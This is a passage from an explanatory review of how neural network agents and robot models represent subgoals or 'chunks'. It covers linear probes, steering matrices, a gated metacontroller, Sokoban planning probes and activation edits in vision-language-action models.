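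The test task for the grid is A, B, C, D, A, B, which is twice as long as any training task. It is also harder because none of its five changes of subgoal appear in the 16 training tasks, where each subgoal leads to only two of the others. For example, only C or D follows A in training, but the test task goes from A to B. The three changes of subgoal in the ant's test task are also missing from training.

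### Reading the subgoal and steering with it

Linear probes predicted the grid network's current subgoal from its activations at a single step. Their accuracy was about 30 percent in the early layers and jumped to about 50 percent around the middle of the network.

Guessing among four subgoals would give 25 percent, but that is too low a baseline. A probe that could read only the previous subgoal would know that just two could follow it, and would be right half the time. If the training tasks were equally common and their parts equally long, such a probe would score about 42 percent overall, counting the first subgoal of each task as a pure guess. So 50 percent is modest evidence that the activations carry the current subgoal. (Hewitt and Liang's random labels would not expose this shortcut, because it comes from the order of the subgoals.)

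A better sign is that the probes gave the correct subgoal more probability as the agent went on, which memory of the previous subgoal would not explain. We should not expect perfect accuracy, since the first few steps towards red and towards green may be identical. The grid's demonstrator follows a known rule, so researchers could calculate the best accuracy any observer could reach and compare the probes with that.

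The next experiment changed the activations. Kobayashi and colleagues added a small controller between two layers:

new activations = *e* + *Ue*

where *e* is the residual stream at the current step and *U* is a matrix of learned numbers. Suppose *e* has only two entries, and *U* adds half of the second entry to the first. Activations of (1, 2) become (2, 2), while activations of (1, 0) stay as they are. The same matrix therefore makes different changes in different situations, which matters because "go to blue" may mean left at one step and up at the next.

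Kobayashi and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true subgoal labels. When they switched on the matrices in the right order and at the right times, the networks completed the test tasks with a high success rate. Without the matrices, they report, sampling actions from the network would complete such a task about once in a million attempts.

This is strong evidence of control over many steps, since one unchanging matrix steers the agent around walls to a goal, and the matrices still work in orders the network never encountered. But the experimenters supplied the labels and decided when to switch matrices. The results show that the network can pursue a subgoal when pushed towards it, but not that it divides its own behaviour at the same places.

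Probes could read the subgoal from the middle of the network almost to the end, but the controllers steered best from the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers gradually turn a subgoal into a particular movement. If so, a change made near the output would come too late.

### A gate that keeps or replaces the code

To remove the labels, Kobayashi and colleagues built what they call a metacontroller. It reads the network's residual stream at mid-depth and produces the matrices itself. At each step it works as follows:

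1. An encoder proposes a code, a list of eight numbers drawn at random from a distribution that the encoder chooses.
2. A gate outputs a number *b* between 0 and 1, based on the current activations, the history and the previous code.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code.
4. A decoder turns the result into a matrix *U*, which changes the residual stream as before.

The mixing rule is

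*z*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) × proposal(*t*) + (1 − *b*(*t*)) × *z*(*t* − 1)

where *z*(*t*) is the code in use at step *t*. Suppose a code is a single number and is 2 at the start.

| Step | Gate | Proposal | Code in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The metacontroller does not use the first two proposals, but it takes the third and keeps it, so the four steps contain two chunks with a boundary at step 3. If the gate had been 0.5 at step 3, the code would have become 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2, or 4, and stayed there. If 2 means "go to red" and 6 means "go to blue", 4 may mean neither. The chunks are clean only if the gate is almost always close to 0 or 1.

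Training adjusts the metacontroller to make the recorded actions more probable, and penalizes proposals that depart from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single number with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the penalty is

½ × (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²)

A proposal that doesn't depend on the recording can match the standard normal curve exactly and incur no penalty, whereas a definite proposal, with *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.1, incurs a penalty of 3.8.

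The penalty on definite proposals indirectly discourages opening the gate. When the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder loses nothing by making one that incurs no penalty. In a 30-step recording with three subgoals, definite proposals at only the three changes would incur a total penalty of 11.4, compared with 114 for definite proposals at every step. LOVE, the compression method described earlier, penalizes each new option in much the same way.

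After training, the gate stayed near 0 for long stretches and briefly jumped to nearly 1. In the published examples, the jumps coincide with changes of subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the division of the ant's behaviour "essentially perfect", but they show three recordings from each environment and report no precision, recall or F1. For a later analysis, they inspected the switching patterns and labelled them as aligned or not.

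The grid examples are stronger evidence than the ant examples. A gate that opened whenever the agent reached a coloured square would find every boundary in the ant's tasks. In the grid, it would open twice as often as it should, because each subgoal covers two colours. The actual gate opened only between pairs, which suggests that the metacontroller learned which colours always go together.

The codes also have some meaning of their own. Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant wander under random codes and kept those active when it reached a given colour. They then inserted the code for blue at step 30 of new runs, sometimes while the ant was heading elsewhere. The ant reached blue in 36 percent of runs, compared with 23 percent without the code. In another test, they inserted the code for colour 1 after the ant had visited colour 0, an order missing from training, and success rose from 10 to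 24 percent.

So the codes influence behaviour, but inserting one is far from a reliable way to control it. If inserting the code for blue never caused a failure, it turned about one in six would-be failures into successes. Some of the remaining failures may come from how the researchers chose the codes, since a code can be active at a blue square without meaning "go to blue".

### Why the network has to stay frozen

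In the standard version, the network is frozen and only the metacontroller learns. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two together, the gate opened only once, at the very beginning, for most settings of the penalty. One unit then covered the whole task, which is the second collapse described for options.

They compared the two versions with a rate-distortion analysis. The rate is the amount of information that the codes carry, measured by the penalty above. The distortion is the error in predicting the recorded actions. Training minimizes

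distortion + *α* × rate

and varying *α* shows how much accuracy each extra bit of information buys. The following numbers are invented, but they have the shape that the researchers found with a frozen network.

| When the gate opens | Rate | Distortion | Total, *α* = 0.1 | Total, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never usefully | 0 | 30 | 30.0 | 30 |
| At the wrong moments | 9 | 24 | 24.9 | 33 |
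| At each change of subgoal | 10 | 12 | 13.0 | 22 |
| At every step | 60 | 10 | 16.0 | 70 |

Going from the second row to the third adds one unit of rate and halves the distortion. Because of this jump, opening the gate at changes of subgoal is the best choice for every *α* between 0.04 and 1.8, so *α* doesn't need fine tuning to produce sensible chunks.

The curve has such a jump when the network is frozen, but not when it trains along with the metacontroller. This is likely because a network that is still training can learn to unpack a whole task from one code. Sending "First A, then C, then B" all at the start takes no more information than sending it in three parts. A frozen network can't unpack a task this way and responds to a steady push by pursuing one subgoal, so the metacontroller has to push again when the subgoal changes.

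If that is right, the boundaries partly reflect how the original network organizes its behaviour, which makes this the study's best evidence that the network itself has something like chunks. The analysis used only one trained network per environment, with ten repeats of the metacontroller's training at each *α*. A null model would also help, such as a frozen network trained on agents that wander without subgoals. If a metacontroller attached to that network found the same boundaries in the same recordings, they would be the metacontroller's product.

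### Learning from a single reward

Kobayashi and colleagues then asked whether the chunks help an agent learn the test tasks when its only reward comes after the last colour. Their method, internal reinforcement learning, replaces the encoder with a new policy that receives only past information, and rounds the gate to fully open or fully closed. The policy chooses a code, the frozen network acts under it until the gate opens, and the policy chooses again.

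Choosing codes instead of single actions shrinks the search. If each code reliably produced one of the grid's four subgoals, a random series of six choices would be right once in 4,096 attempts, about 240 times as often as sampling single actions. Learning from a success is also easier, because the reward depends on about six choices instead of dozens of moves.

The method reached high success rates in both environments. (For the ant, the scores are relative to the agent that made the recordings, which completed only 70 percent of such tasks.) Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

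- reinforcement learning on single actions, starting from the same trained network
- a metacontroller whose gate was always open
- a metacontroller trained together with the network
- a version of CompILE, adapted to the same architecture

The most useful comparison is with the agent whose gate was always open. It started with a fairly high success rate, so changing the residual stream helped it explore even without chunks. But it couldn't build on its successes, which suggests that holding a code for many steps matters for learning.

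It is unclear how much the exact boundaries matter. A gate that opened every ten steps would also hold its codes between openings, but the researchers didn't test one. CompILE's failure is harder to interpret because they had to alter the method considerably. They also chose each method's settings, including those for discovering chunks, by how well the agent later learned the test task. This treats the methods equally, but it means rewards had some influence on which "unsupervised" chunks were used.

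### Chunks in the network or in the controller

The gate explicitly records where chunks start and end, and overwriting the code can change many later actions. But both are part of the metacontroller, which the designers added to a network that had no such variables. The original network is in this way like Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making model, whose context patterns influenced long stretches of behaviour though it had no unit for "add sugar".

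During training, the metacontroller's encoder also receives a summary of the whole recording, including what the agent will do later, which an acting agent wouldn't have. The designers included the summary because the first steps toward a subgoal aren't enough to identify it with certainty. The gate doesn't receive the summary, so it can operate while an agent acts. But it does receive the previous code, which could carry some information about the future during training. Scoring the gate on new recordings, with codes chosen only from the past, would show how well it finds boundaries without that information.

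The environments make the problem easier in other ways. Every task consists of a few discrete subgoals that recur exactly, so there is a correct way to divide it into chunks, and a switching gate suits it. The steps in making coffee overlap, since the water heats while the person grinds the beans. The metacontroller also needed clean data. The original network tolerated recordings with random wrong moves, but the metacontroller found better chunks as the recordings got closer to ideal behaviour, and the researchers gave it the cleanest ones they could make.

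The researchers did not test the method on a large language model or on natural video, though they propose language models as a next step. They also caution that its advantage over other methods was found in a controlled setting. There is little independent support so far. According to Ecosyste.ms' *metacontroller*, a directory page that copies the description of an outside reimplementation, contributors have brought the code to a "working state" on another grid world, BabyAI. The page gives no results, and no replication seems to have been published.

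### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban offer another example of control over many steps. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned from rewards rather than recordings, and nobody gave them a planning procedure.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that runs its three layers three times before each move. Its activations keep the layout of the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. Linear probes on those numbers predict the direction in which the player, or a box, will later move from that square. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows showing the planned route. The researchers used levels that a player can't solve by always choosing the move with the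 most immediate gain, so the arrows have to reflect more than the obvious next move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes in a similar way. A later analysis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), describes the plan they found as causal, meaning the network acts on it.

To alter such a plan, Bush and colleagues added a vector to the activations, while Taufeeque and colleagues also removed the signal for competing directions. Suppose a square has a strength of 4 for "right" and 0 for "up". Adding 3 to "up" leaves "right" ahead, so the player may carry on as before. Setting "right" to 0 as well puts "up" ahead. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the plan, because the edit may have been too weak.

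*Path Channels* reads the plan directly from particular channels in the network, without probes. The plan is therefore close to explicit by the definition used here, although someone first had to identify which channels to read.

A map of arrows gives the next direction at every square but doesn't mark where one part of the solution ends and another begins, so it still isn't a set of chunks. The route of one box to one target would be a natural candidate for a chunk. To test whether the network represents that route as a unit, researchers could reverse the first arrow and see whether the network redraws the rest of the route towards the same target. If it did, the steps would depend on their shared target, but if only the altered step changed, the plan would be closer to a list of separate moves.

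### Phases in a robot's activations

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate". They are larger than Kobayashi and colleagues' networks and act in more realistic settings, so they are a better test of whether chunks appear outside tasks designed to have them.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a model for picking up and placing objects. One part processes the images and the instruction, and another part, called the action expert, produces the movements. In the action expert, the activations for reaching, grasping, transporting and placing form four distinct clusters.

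The researchers then tested what the clusters respond to by freezing the simulated arm for several actions. When the arm stopped during a reach, the decoded phase shifted towards grasping, which should not happen if the clusters represent the whole reach. The share of steps with a command to close the gripper also rose by 43 percentage points. When the arm stopped while placing an object, the decoded phase mostly stayed the same, but the share of steps with a close command fell by 68 points, so the robot tended to let go. Pausing during transport did not affect the gripper.

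The researchers think this happens because MolmoBot doesn't receive its previous actions and has to work out the phase afresh each time it produces new movements. In the demonstrations, the arm probably stood still whenever the gripper opened or closed, so a motionless arm became a cue to open or close it. The clusters match human labels for the phases, but at least for reaching, they depend on the current motion and don't last through an interruption. The signal for contact with the object was more robust, remaining readable well above chance when the researchers moved the object into or out of the gripper at unexpected times.

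Phase also doesn't fully identify a chunk, because reaching for the cup and reaching for the plate are both "reach". *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) probes another robot model, OpenVLA, for a more specific target, the object the arm should be moving towards.

### Changing what the robot does

Nobody edited the phase in MolmoBot, but edits to other quantities show a difficulty that such an experiment would face. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a wrist turned further than it really was, the robot corrected the nonexistent error by turning its wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. They call such a quantity a belief, and distinguish it from an action, such as the command to close the gripper, which changes the behaviour directly when edited.

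If a chunk variable sets what a robot does, overwriting "grind the beans" with "pour" might make the robot start pouring. If the variable instead records which stage the robot has reached, the same edit might make it skip ahead to clearing away. So a researcher needs to say beforehand which result to expect.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features tied to events in a robot's task. They found candidate events using only the path of the robot's hand, keeping the fewest points that would reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. They grouped similar points within each task and kept the groups that occurred in at least half of the runs. Then they ranked autoencoder features by whether their activity spiked or stepped up or down at those moments, and switched off the top features one at a time.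 The table gives the average share of tasks completed in simulation, for OpenVLA and for one layer of the action expert in π0.5, a second robot model.

| Feature switched off | OpenVLA | π0.5, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Changes at events | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active around events | 63.8% | 0.2% |
| Most active overall | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Random | 68.7% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events clearly matter more than features that are merely active. In π0.5's action expert, any highly ranked feature is essential, so the result there doesn't show that events are special. Even the OpenVLA features may not be specific to particular events. Jin and colleagues found that switching off features chosen for one task harmed other tasks almost as much, which suggests that these features contribute to movement in general.

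A drop in success also shows only that the edit disrupted the robot's behaviour. Removing a chunk for grasping should leave the robot able to reach, and then make it fail in a predictable way. Amplifying features had more specific effects. Two of the features in π0.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher while still completing the task. But Jin and colleagues found it harder to produce a new behaviour with one feature, because a new behaviour takes several coordinated actions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that also steers robots along directions for qualities such as speed. These edits change how a robot carries out part of its task, whereas a chunk should determine which part it carries out.

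There is some evidence that models that guide robots through buildings are influenced by the current step in their directions. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports that these models are especially sensitive to verbs from the active subtask, such as "stop". This could be because they keep track of their place in the instructions, or because they match each verb to what is in view.

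*When to Switch* (2026) reports the most direct test of a boundary variable in a robot. Its model predicts when the next transition will come and uses that prediction to generate actions. The researchers shifted the prediction while keeping everything else the same, and measured when the gripper opened or closed. For each step of shift, the gripper's switch moved by only 0.23 steps on training demonstrations and 0.28 on new ones. It always moved in the same direction as the prediction, so the variable does influence timing, but most of the timing must come from what the robot observes. Replacing the prediction with zeros hardly changed when the gripper switched, though the robot more often failed to switch at all.
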